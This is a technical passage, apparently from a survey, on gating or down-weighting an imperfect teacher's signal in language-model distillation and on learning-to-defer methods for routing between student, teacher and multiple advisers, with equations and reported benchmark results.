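The designer first chooses whether the gate changes from token to token, shuts after a certain length of prefix, or keeps one value for a whole problem. A token-level gate could in principle remove a single bad step, but verifiers usually grade only finished solutions, so there is little hard evidence about individual tokens.

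The evidence can be the teacher's own probabilities, which require nothing extra, or verified results, which require ground truth. A hard gate is always 0 or 1, while a soft gate can take values in between, which suits unreliable evidence. The designer also has to choose f_t. Setting it to zero, called masking, means the student learns nothing from the item. Alternatively, the student can learn from another signal there, such as an outcome reward.

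### Changing the loss where the teacher is unsure

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, from March 2026, uses the teacher's entropy as its evidence. The method applies reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy H_t is above a threshold τ:

$$L_t = D_{\text{reverse},t} + \mathbb{1}[H_t > \tau]\,D_{\text{forward},t}$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers set τ to 0.8, which added forward KL at about 15% to 20% of token positions. They computed the forward KL over the teacher's 16 most probable tokens.

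The aim was to preserve variety, which reverse KL tends to reduce. After ordinary on-policy distillation, only 6.8% of the student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

Three smaller students were distilled from Qwen3-8B and tested on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation in percentage points.

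| Student | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| 1.7 billion | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| 4 billion | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The second column improves more, as one would expect if the student had kept a wider range of approaches. Which tokens get the extra loss also seems to matter. On four of the benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 31.7% with the entropy rule, 30.4% with ordinary distillation, and 29.4% with forward KL at a random fifth of the tokens.

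These differences may not be much larger than chance. Accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 was 67.6% with the threshold τ at 1.0, 64.8% at 1.2 and 67.6% again at 1.4. The threshold itself is unlikely to have caused a drop of about three points and then a full recovery, so accuracy probably varies between training runs by more than the one-point gain on that benchmark.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, later tried the method with a different kind of teacher, a copy of the student that could read the reference solution. The method scored lower than their ungated baseline at 1.7 billion parameters (39.4% against 42.3%) and 4 billion (62.0% against 62.6%), but higher at 8 billion (64.7% against 63.7%). Their baseline used forward KL throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding forward KL selectively.

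The method can't stop a confident error, because it uses ordinary reverse KL wherever the teacher is confident, whether the teacher is right or wrong. In the earlier example of a confidently wrong digit, the teacher's entropy was only 0.20. Even an equal split between a right token and a wrong one has an entropy of only 0.69, which is below the threshold. Where entropy exceeds the threshold, the student imitates more of the teacher's distribution.

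A gate that ignored the teacher at tokens where the teacher is uncertain would remove some errors, but not the most harmful ones. In the earlier example, a confident error pushed the student about seven times as hard as a hesitant one. If a training run contained equal numbers of each, removing all the hesitant errors would halve the number of errors but reduce their combined push by only about 13%.

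### Testing the teacher on every problem

*Verify Before You Distill* bases its gate on verified results instead, since the teacher's confidence barely predicted its reliability in code. For each problem, training goes through these steps:

1. The student writes four solutions. At the same time, the teacher solves the problem three times from scratch.
2. A verifier marks the teacher's three attempts.
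3. The teacher scores every token of the student's solutions, and the verifier marks those solutions too.
4. If at least two of the teacher's attempts passed, each token's advantage is the teacher's log-ratio. Otherwise, every token in a solution gets that solution's GRPO advantage.
5. The training code updates the student with the chosen advantages.

The two signals never mix on the same problem. If R is the teacher's true reliability on the problem, the chance that the gate opens is the chance of exactly two passes plus the chance of three:

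$$P(\text{open}) = 3R^2(1-R) + R^3 = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

The table compares this rule with three rules that use five attempts.

| Passes required | R = 0.3 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.896 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.832 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.942 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.328 |

With three attempts at a problem, a teacher that fails it 70% of the time still passes the gate about once in five. The gate draws new attempts each time training returns to the problem, so this teacher has a 52% chance of passing at least once in three visits. Increasing the number of attempts to five helps only a little.

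The AllSpark Team trained students with 4 and 35 billion parameters, using a separate student and teacher for each of mathematics, code and instruction following. These are the average scores over seven benchmarks:

| | 4B student | 35B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Distillation without a gate | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Distillation with the gate | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| The teachers | 57.6 | 64.9 |

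The gate improved the average in every domain at both student sizes, by 0.55 to 2.47 points. The clearest case was the 35-billion-parameter student on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Distillation raised its score only from 60.0 to 60.2 without the gate, but to 64.0 with it, above the teacher's 62.7. When a single student learned all three domains, the gate added 1.14 points at the smaller size and 0.95 at the larger.

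However, its lead over the best competing method was only 0.16 points at 4 billion parameters, and three of the seven benchmarks used one attempt per problem, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

The team also varied the threshold, using five teacher attempts per problem and the smaller student in mathematics. Accuracy was highest on all three contests when the gate required three passes out of five, beating ungated distillation by 1.9 to 3.7 points. Requiring all five passes put the student 2.3 points below ungated distillation on one contest, HMMT.

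The admission probabilities may explain why both extremes do worse. Requiring all five passes rejects a teacher with a reliability of 0.8 two thirds of the time, while requiring only one admits a teacher with a reliability of 0.3 five times out of six. Exactly where the peak lies is less certain, because a gain of 3.7 points on a 30-problem contest is about one extra problem.

The extra attempts added little time in this setup because the teacher's machines had been mostly idle while the student wrote. Their average utilisation rose from 9.8% to 78.9% in one of the smaller student's runs. The gate lengthened the average training step by 5.9% in a matched comparison on code with the larger student. A developer who pays for the teacher by the token would have to pay for three more full solutions per problem.

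### Masking or replacing the signal

The gains above come from two changes: the gate removes the teacher's signal on some problems and replaces it with an outcome reward. To separate their effects, the AllSpark Team ran a version that only removes the signal. The table gives average scores.

| Training | No gate | Masking | GRPO when shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
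| Mathematics, 35B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Three subjects, 4B | 53.4 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| Three subjects, 35B | 61.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 |

The gain from masking measures how much the student benefits from losing bad guidance alone. In mathematics, masking raised the larger student's score by 0.07 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the reward. It accounted for about half of the benefit for the smaller student. In the runs with three subjects, masking accounted for most of the benefit at 35 billion parameters and did better than the reward at 4 billion.

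GRPO has an effect only when the student's attempts at a problem have mixed results. On the mathematics problems where the gate shut, results were mixed in 79% of the smaller student's groups of four attempts and 85% of the larger student's. A reward is therefore the better default on problems the student sometimes solves, and it has the same effect as masking on problems the student never solves. The reward requires a verifier for the student's work, but a developer who runs this gate already has one.

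### What the verified answer leaves open

The verifier checks only final answers, so a teacher that reaches the right answer through a faulty step still passes. The gate also tests whether the teacher can solve a problem from scratch, but the teacher's task is to score a student's text, which may already contain a mistake. The earlier experiment with wrong prefixes showed how badly a teacher can do after a mistake, even on problems it usually solves from scratch. The AllSpark gate would usually open on such problems and apply the teacher's scores to every token, including those after the student's mistake.

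A developer who can verify every answer may not need a teacher. Each AllSpark teacher started from the same base model as the student and was trained with GRPO in its subject, so the teachers' scores show what outcome rewards achieved without distillation. The teachers scored higher than the gated students, by 0.9 points at the smaller size and 1.4 at the larger. The comparison doesn't equalise computing time, but it gives no reason to train a teacher solely to distil it into one student of the same size.

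A teacher that already exists can still be worth using, because distillation may take far less computing time than reinforcement learning. It can also help on problems the student never solves, where GRPO has nothing to reward, but this gate turns off the teacher's signal if the teacher usually fails those problems too. Distillation can also combine several specialists into one model, as in the runs with three subjects. The gate can't run without a verifier, and developers depend on the teacher most when they don't have one.

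### Turning the signal down instead of off

Ignoring a teacher completely on the problems it fails can waste good guidance. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*. They distilled Qwen3-8B into a 4-billion-parameter student, using solutions collected from the student in advance. The teacher tried each problem once, and they varied the weight of its signal on the problems it got wrong.

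| Weight on problems the teacher failed | Average on three mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| Full | 55.0% |
| Zero | 55.5% |
| The same reduced weight for all | 56.4% |
| 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35, depending on the solution | 57.1% |

Masking the teacher's signal gained only half a point, while reducing its weight gained 1.4 points. A single failed attempt is weak evidence against the teacher. Reducing the weight limits the damage if the teacher is unreliable and keeps some of the benefit if it was only unlucky.

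To set the weights in the last row, the researchers first trained a copy of the student only on problems that the teacher had solved. They then compared the copy with the original student on each token of the student's solutions to the failed problems:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi_{+}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π₊ is the copy and π₀ is the original student. A solution got the highest weight if its tokens had become more likely fairly consistently, and the lowest if they had become less likely or had changed erratically. Ai and colleagues note that this doesn't test whether a token is correct. A false step will score well if it resembles what the student learned from the teacher's successes. The extra training roughly doubled the cost, from 10.6 to 22.0 GPU-hours.

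*Trust the Right Teacher* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had better evidence because it could check individual tokens. The student model is given a screenshot and writes the coordinates of the place to click. The teacher is a version of the same model that is shown the target highlighted. Suppose the target runs from 412 to 438 horizontally and the student has written "4". If the teacher's most probable next digit is 2, the number can still land inside the target, so the teacher's digit passes the check. If it is 7, the digit fails. If the student had started with "5", every next digit would fail.

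They also multiplied the weight of each coordinate digit by three times the teacher's probability for its top digit. With this scaling, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 70.2% with no gate, 71.5% with a hard gate that dropped the failing digits, and 72.2% with a soft gate that halved their weight. Without the scaling, the soft gate lowered accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 70.0%.

In practice, the soft gate more than halved the average weight when the teacher's top digit was incompatible with the target. In a sample of 565 digits, the top digit had an average probability of 0.71 when it was compatible and 0.30 when it wasn't, so the average weights were about 2.1 and 0.45, a ratio of nearly five to one. The teacher's confidence helped separate the two cases, but this teacher could see the answer, and the same scaling may not work with one that can't.

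Ai and colleagues tested three other selective methods, developed by other groups, that filter or reweight the teacher's signal. All three did worse than plain on-policy distillation. With the 4-billion-parameter student, they averaged 51.0% to 52.7% on the mathematics contests, against 54.4% for plain distillation, and they also scored lower with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but a developer who adopts a gate should still train a student without it for comparison, because the gate may be reducing accuracy.

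Verified results can also control the teacher's signal for individual student solutions. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier to decide when to trust the teacher's preference between solutions, so the method is close to combining imitation with rewards.

### Stopping part-way through a failed solution

When a student's solution fails, the verifier shows that there is an error but not where it is. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the student's probabilities to update the teacher, therefore leaves failed solutions out of that update. Wang and colleagues instead keep the beginning of each failed solution, arguing that the teacher is more reliable before the student's mistakes have built up.

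As in the test of the entropy-aware method, the teacher was the same model as the student, but with the reference solution added to its input. Even with this help, the teacher became less likely to complete the student's failed solutions correctly as they grew longer. This decline did not occur for the student's successful solutions.

To choose a cutoff, the researchers averaged the teacher's entropy from the start of each solution up to token n:

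$$\bar H_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} H_k$$

They plotted this average separately for correct and incorrect solutions. The two curves were nearly the same at first, but later the curve for incorrect solutions stayed higher. The curves last crossed at about 100 tokens, so training used reverse KL on only the first 100 tokens of every failed solution and forward KL on all of each successful one.

Averaged over three mathematics contests, the method beat ungated self-distillation by 2.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 2.3 at 4 billion and 2.7 at 8 billion. Part of this gain comes from the choice of KL direction, but removing only the cutoff also lowered accuracy, as did extending it to successful solutions.

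The method also did less damage to other skills. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 53.5% to 45.5% with ungated self-distillation, but only to 52.5% with this method.

These results support the earlier doubt about using position-weighted distillation, which favours late tokens, on failed solutions.

However, the gain doesn't prove that the later guidance was harmful. The loss is an average over the tokens it covers, so in a failed solution of 5,000 tokens, the cutoff makes each of the first 100 count 50 times as much. Some of the gain may come from this extra weight on the start of the solution. A single cutoff also can't match where each error occurs. If the student goes wrong at token 30, the loss still includes 70 tokens after the mistake, and if it goes wrong at token 3,000, the cutoff discards 2,900 tokens of sound work.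 A teacher without the reference solution would probably need a different cutoff.

### A gate that covered only part of the loss

In *EchoDistill*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) audited a gate by measuring what happened on questions where the teacher was wrong. They trained a model to answer questions about recordings in which the noise was ten times as powerful as the original sound. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, which was given the clean versions.

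The student earned a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus for agreeing with the teacher:

$$r + \beta\,b\,e^{-D}$$

Here r is the reward for the answer, D measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's, and β sets the size of the bonus. The gate b is 1 if the student's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the student can't earn a bonus for agreeing with the teacher on a wrong answer. In the audit, 97.8% of the teacher signals that the researchers had verified as wrong stayed out of the reward.

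The table gives accuracy on the 3,596 audited questions. The middle column combines two groups that the paper reports separately.

| Training | All questions | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 72.4% | 39.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty towards the teacher | 61.5% | 73.6% | 43.3% |
| *EchoDistill* without the gate | 61.1% | 74.7% | 40.6% |
| *EchoDistill* with the gate | 63.0% | 76.8% | 42.1% |

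The gated model had the best overall accuracy, but its whole advantage over GRPO came from questions that the teacher got right. On questions that the teacher got wrong, it scored 1.2 points lower than GRPO and 1.5 points higher than the ungated version. The percentages imply about 1,430 such questions, so these differences are 17 and 22 answers, and either could be chance.

The gate applied only to the bonus. The training objective also contained an ordinary distillation loss, which pulled the student towards the teacher's probabilities on every solution, whether or not the teacher was right. So the wrong signals that the gate kept out of the reward could still reach the student through that loss.

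The 97.8% is also weak evidence that the gate worked, because the GRPO comparison scored 98.0% on the same measure without such a gate. A better audit would list every term in the loss that uses the teacher's probabilities, check which ones the gate controls, and compare students trained with and without the gate on questions the teacher gets wrong.

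## Learning when to defer, and to whom

The designer of a gate sets its rule in advance, for example that two of the teacher's three attempts must pass. Learning to defer instead fits the rule to past cases in which ground truth shows whether the student and the teacher were right. Most of the theory concerns decisions made while a system is in use, such as whether a program should read an X-ray itself or pass it to a radiologist. A developer can apply the same rule during training to decide whether the student should imitate or ignore the teacher's answer to a problem.

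### From abstaining to deferring

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the subject back to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c. A program that is right with probability p expects to lose 1 − p by answering, so it should answer when

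$$p \ge 1-c$$

If c is 0.1, the program answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

Chow's cost c is the same for every problem, but a teacher's reliability varies. A teacher might be right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on conditional probability. A developer who treats asking the teacher as abstaining might set c to 0.1, the teacher's average error rate. A student that is 60% sure of its answer to a conditional probability problem would then defer, raising its chance of error from 40% to 50%.

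Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, avoid this by replacing the constant with the adviser's actual errors. An adviser here can be a teacher, another model or a person. With J advisers, the deferral loss on one problem is

$$\ell = \mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[r(x)=j]\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]+c_j\bigr)$$

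where y is the correct answer, h(x) is the student's answer and m_j is adviser j's. The rule r(x) is 0 if the student answers and j if it defers to adviser j, and c_j is the cost of asking. The system pays for an error in whichever answer it uses.

Let p_S(x) be the chance that the student's best answer is right, and R_j(x) the local reliability of adviser j. The rule with the lowest expected loss picks the adviser with the highest R_j(x) − c_j and defers to it if

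$$R_j(x) - c_j > p_S(x)$$

Suppose conditional probability makes up 10% of the problems, and the student is right 80% of the time on everything else. The teacher must then be right 94.4% of the time on everything else to average 90%.

| Who answers | Conditional probability | Everything else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the student | 60% | 80% | 78% |
| Always the teacher | 50% | 94.4% | 90% |
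| The best rule, if asking is free | 60% | 94.4% | 91% |

Under the best rule, the student ignores the teacher on the one topic where the student is more reliable. If the penalty for asking exceeds 0.144, the student should answer everything itself.

*Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) describes the same comparison as a balance of gains and harms. Deferring to the teacher produces a gain when the student is wrong and the teacher is right, and a harm when the reverse is true. If the two models' errors on conditional probability are independent, deferring produces a gain in 20% of cases and a harm in 30%.

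Systems that route work between language models often leave out part of this balance. The router in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) predicts only how often the small model is right, so it can't distinguish problems the large model can solve from those neither model can. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains on cases where the small model is wrong and the large one is right, which accounts for the gains from deferring but not the harms. In the example, that system would defer on conditional probability at any threshold below 20%. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) assumes that the larger model is at least as good at every step, which isn't true of a teacher with a weak topic.

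### Turning the rule into something trainable

Training adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss only counts errors, so it gives no such direction. A tiny change in a parameter usually changes no decision, so the loss stays the same, and when a decision flips, the loss jumps.

Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should produce the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For a single adviser with no cost of asking, their surrogate is

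$$L = -\log q_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where the probabilities q cover all the answers plus "defer" and add up to 1. When the adviser is wrong, only the first term remains, and this is the usual loss for learning the correct answer. When the adviser is right, the second term also raises the probability of deferring. With unlimited data, the minimum is at

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{1+R} \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{R}{1+R}$$

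where p_k is the true probability that answer k is correct and R is the adviser's reliability on this problem. On conditional probability, the student's best answer gets 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 and "defer" gets 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, so the student answers. On everything else, the values are 0.41 and 0.49, and it defers.

This surrogate is consistent, meaning that the decisions approach the best possible rule as its average value approaches the minimum. But the guarantee assumes that the model can represent any function, and real models can't. Realizable consistency is a guarantee for a restricted family of models. It means that if some student and deferral rule in the family would together make no errors, minimising the surrogate within the family finds such a pair.

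Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that neither property implies the other. The 2020 surrogate was later shown to lack realizable consistency, and a 2024 paper found losses with both properties for a single adviser. Mao and colleagues extended this result to several advisers, but when the student and the rule train together, they prove both properties for only one loss in their family. Neither guarantee's conditions hold when the student is limited and nobody always gets the topic right. A developer can use the theory to rule out a loss that would mislead training even with unlimited data, but not to predict how well a given rule will work.

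### Several advisers

The obvious extension of the 2020 surrogate adds one term for each adviser that is right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this distorts training. If six of eight advisers are right about a problem, it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Advisers mostly agree on easy problems, so training concentrates on problems where the choice of adviser hardly matters.

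Redundant advisers also narrow the gap between the scores. With one teacher at 50% and a student at 60%, the scores at the minimum were 0.40 and 0.33, but with eight copies of that teacher they fall to 0.12 and 0.10. The order is still correct, but a small estimation error can reverse it.

A method called PiCCE removes the extra weight by crediting only the highest-scoring correct adviser. Training then lowers the scores of the other correct advisers. In a synthetic test, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on cases that other advisers also got right.

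Montreuil and colleagues instead separate the estimates. Their decoupled surrogate gives the student its ordinary loss and each adviser a yes-or-no prediction of its own:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl[t_j\log u_j(x) + (1-t_j)\log\bigl(1-u_j(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here t_j is 1 if adviser j was right and 0 otherwise, u_j(x) is its estimated reliability on problem x, and λ sets the total weight of the advisers' terms. The system defers when the highest u_j exceeds the student's highest answer probability. With this loss, the system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time in the specialist test.

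Their theorem limits how much the system can lose by minimising the surrogate imperfectly:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{defer}} - \mathcal{E}^{*}_{\text{defer}} \le \max\left\{2\sqrt{2},\ \sqrt{\frac{2J}{\lambda}}\right\}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{sur}} - \mathcal{E}^{*}_{\text{sur}}}$$

The system's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most a constant times the square root of how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum. The constant is 2√2, about 2.8, if each adviser's weight λ/J is at least a quarter. If λ/J stays fixed, the constant doesn't grow as advisers are added, whereas the comparable constant for the additive loss is √(2(J+1)), which grows with J.

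The bound is too loose to certify a particular system. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best, the surrogate loss would have to be within about 0.0000125 of its minimum. With λ/J fixed, each new adviser adds a full term to the loss, so the distance from the minimum, which appears under the square root, can still grow.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, the decoupled system reached 91.9% accuracy with 32 redundant simulated advisers, compared with 90.8% for a classifier working alone. A system trained with a rival loss, the asymmetric softmax, fell from 86.0% with eight advisers to 78.3% with 32.

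The result on a forest-cover dataset is less encouraging. Five trained models acted as advisers, and a perfect choice among models would have beaten the best single one by 9.8 points. The decoupled system reached 93.4%, but its own classifier scored 94.1%. If the 94.1% covers all inputs, as the paper's other results suggest, deferring made the system slightly worse.

### Training the student and the rule together or separately

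In one-stage training, the student and the deferral rule learn at the same time. In two-stage training, the student is fixed and only the rule learns, with the student as one of the candidates. Two-stage training suits a finished language model. Although the model's solutions are free text rather than choices among fixed labels, the developer only has to estimate how likely each candidate's solution is to be right.

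One-stage training, which trains the student and the deferral rule together, can make better use of a small student. Mozannar and Sontag simulated data with two groups, one of which the adviser already handled well, and used a linear student that couldn't fit both. Over 200 trials, joint training was on average 6.4 points more accurate than training the student and a model of the adviser's reliability separately and comparing their confidence to decide when to defer. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images, the joint system scored 70.1% and the separate one 62.3%.

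Like that weaker separate method, the decoupled surrogate learns the answers and the adviser's reliability as distinct tasks and then compares them. It therefore loses some of the benefit of specialisation, but it is stable with many advisers.

Specialisation is a drawback if the student must later work without its teacher. The simulated student did best when training left out its loss on every example the adviser got right. That makes sense if the adviser will always be available, but a student trained this way for independent use would miss most of what its teacher could have taught it.

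### Experiments with whole answers

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested whether a trained deferral rule beats a simple confidence threshold, using 1,218 prompts and a preregistered analysis. The small model was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the larger Gemma 4 31B. At four preset deferral rates, a rule learned from validation data did no better than deferring the answers with the lowest top probability, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.41 points. Another version of the small model scored 94.1% alone and 92.9% after passing a tenth of its prompts to Gemma.

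An adviser with lower average accuracy can still help. *System Switch* (2026) gave a fast decision model 600 questions about which command to choose and passed the 30% of decisions with the lowest confidence to a slower model. The fast model alone was right 56% of the time.

| Adviser | Accuracy alone | Gain over deferring at random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 with reasoning | 69% | 15 points |
| Qwen3.6 without reasoning | 58% | 7 points |
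| Gemma 4 with reasoning | 50% | 13 points |

Gemma 4 was the weakest of the three, but deferring to it raised the system's accuracy to 67%. Qwen3.6 without reasoning was more accurate but helped less, because it shared the fast model's bias towards collecting items. That bias accounted for 97% of its errors. With reasoning, Qwen3.6 raised the system's accuracy to 75%, above either model alone. These figures come from an offline test, and the slower model can't respond within the half-second available for each decision.

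A rule based only on the problem is harder to get right, because it must predict reliability on that kind of problem from the wording. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) examined 12 routers and found that they mostly learn which models are strong overall, so they pick the top-ranked model far more often than they should. Such a router would send conditional probability problems to the teacher along with everything else. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) built a router that avoids several common faults of commercial ones, but with a well-chosen pair of models, its performance was within noise of random routing.

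Learned routing did better in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026), where small models could consult a bank of stored feedback from a larger one. A router decided for each problem whether to use the bank. Routing gave the best accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and at every model size its average was at least four points above both always using the bank and never using it. Here the bank clearly hurt performance on problems that the small model could already solve, so the router could gain a lot by skipping it on those problems.

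### Deferring part of a solution

Deferring a whole solution to the stronger model discards the steps the student got right. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) let a small summarising model, T5-small, pass individual tokens to the larger T5-base. To train the deferral rule, they labelled whether each model's next token appeared in the reference summary, so the labels also marked the larger model's errors.

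They measured each rule by how far it reduced the system's loss across all deferral rates, compared with deferring at random.

| What the small model hands over | Rule | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|
| The whole summary | Best of several | 0.35% |
| Everything after one point | Learned | 2.35% |
| Single tokens | Entropy | 5.09% |
| Single tokens | Top probability | 5.48% |
| Single tokens | Learned | 7.63% |
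| Any number of tokens | Perfect | 15.48% |

For single tokens, the learned rule achieved about half of the possible improvement and clearly beat both confidence rules. The first two results could be due to chance, since they varied by 3.5 to 4 points between runs. This is only modest evidence about long reasoning, because the summaries had at most 20 tokens and a word that appears in the reference can still be wrong in context.

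When a model reasons in steps, the timing of a deferral also matters. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) treats routing as a sequence of decisions, where the value of handing off a step depends on the text before it and on what will follow. Teachers often fail to recover from a wrong prefix, so a student that asks for help only after making a mistake may be asking too late.

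Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RelayLLM*, trained a student to ask for help while writing. It can produce a command that requests a certain number of tokens from the teacher, and it then continues from the extended text. Training used GRPO with rewards that depended on how the other attempts at the same problem had gone:

- If any attempt succeeded without help, an unaided correct answer earned 1.5. A correct answer with help earned 1 minus the teacher's share of the tokens.
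- If only attempts with help succeeded, attempts that didn't ask for help lost 1 point.
- If every attempt failed, those that had asked for help earned a small reward equal to the teacher's share of the tokens.

Qwen3-1.7B's score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 49.5%, while the teacher, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1.07% of the tokens. GRPO without a teacher reached 44.1%, and the teacher alone scored 54.1%.

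The reward for asking on failed problems encourages deferral even where the teacher doesn't help. Without it, accuracy fell to 47.6%, probably because the reward had kept the student trying the command. But Huang and colleagues had first removed every problem that the teacher solved less than half the time. With those problems left in, the teacher wrote three times as many tokens and accuracy was 0.8 points lower. The filter made training more efficient, but it also removed most of the examples that could have taught the student when not to trust the teacher.

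The student also learned to depend on help. When the command is blocked, the published scores average 44.2%, almost the same as with GRPO alone. Even a teacher weaker than the student gave better results than no teacher, so part of the loss comes from interrupting the student's habit of relying on help rather than from missing knowledge.

*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a model that can work without outside experts. During reinforcement learning, the model learns when to consult them, and it is then tested without them. On competition mathematics, it scored five points higher on average than a model trained by reinforcement learning without experts.

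### Labels, rare errors and stale rules

Every method that learns how reliable the teacher is needs cases with both the teacher's answer and the ground truth, which random spot checks can supply. If the teacher's own answers serve as the ground truth, the teacher appears to be right every time, and the trained rule always defers.

A developer can train a deferral system even when human answers are available for only some of the examples. Mozannar and Sontag had a simulated human's answers for 5,000 images and correct labels for another 50,000. They trained a model to predict where the human would err, used its predictions in place of the missing answers, and trained the deferral system on all the images. It reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the simulated human alone and 95.1% for the method that compares separately trained confidences.

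When the teacher is rarely wrong, the number of teacher errors in the data matters more than the number of labels. One term in Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the system's loss is as large as if the deferral rule had trained on only nP/2 examples, where n is the number of labelled cases and P is the teacher's error rate. With 10,000 labels and a 1% error rate, that is 50 examples. Such terms usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this one would be about 14 times as large as if all 10,000 examples counted.

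If the labelled data contain ten conditional probability problems and the teacher gets five right, the 95% interval for its reliability on them runs from 19% to 81%, which is too wide to tell whether a student with 60% accuracy should defer. Even with 50 right out of 100, the interval runs from 40% to 60%. A deferral rule trained on sparse data will tend to apply the teacher's average reliability to topics the rule has hardly seen, and so defer where it shouldn't.

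The student's estimate of its own accuracy must also be correct. A student that is 60% likely to be right but reports 95% will keep its answer even when a teacher that is 90% likely to be right is available.

Deferral rules also go out of date. If the student starts at 40% on conditional probability, it should defer to a teacher at 50%. Once training has brought the student to 60%, following the same rule lowers its accuracy on that topic by ten points. In *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning*, the router used the bank on 40.7% of school-level problems for a 3-billion-parameter model but only 14.5% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Changing the teacher can also make a rule outdated. When Huang and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter teacher with a larger one at test time, accuracy fell slightly.

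Retraining the rule takes time and labels. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) found that routers needed much more labelled data than the classifiers they chose between. They then corrected a trained router with 1,000 more labels and 20,000 unlabelled cases, using the prediction-powered method described earlier for spot checks. In a simulation, this fixed 10.65% of the routing decisions and introduced errors in 1.45%.

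A teacher's reliability at solving problems from scratch doesn't depend on the student. If the developer estimates the two models' reliability separately, they only have to update the student's estimate when the student improves. But the teacher's reliability on a single step depends on the student's prefix, so the teacher's estimate may need updating too.

Most of the theory also assumes a fixed set of advisers, though *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) does not. If the problems or the teacher change, a deferral rule can keep the developer from noticing. Once the rule stops consulting the teacher on a topic, the developer sees no new answers that would show the teacher has become reliable there. To prevent this, the developer can ask the teacher about a few randomly chosen problems that the rule would have withheld, and check the answers.

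## Using several teachers

A deferral rule picks one adviser for each problem. A developer with several teachers can instead give each problem to all of them and either take a vote on the answer or average the scores they assign to each token. The developer can also check only the problems on which the teachers disagree. Many training pipelines do none of this and instead send each problem to one specialist, such as a mathematics teacher for mathematics problems.

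Routing adds no redundancy, because each problem still has only one teacher. If the mathematics specialist treats dependent events as independent, the coding specialist can't correct the error because it never receives those problems. *Verify Before You Distill* criticises existing multi-teacher methods for choosing a teacher by subject and then using its signal without testing it on the problem at hand.

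### Voting and flagging when errors overlap

Suppose three teachers each get 10% of yes-or-no problems wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose that all three fail together on 5% of the problems and err independently on the rest, while each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. On the other 95% of problems, each teacher then errs 5.3% of the time and the majority 0.8%, so the majority's overall error rate is

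$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.008 = 0.058$$

Voting removes most of the scattered errors and none of the shared ones. Flagging has the same weakness.

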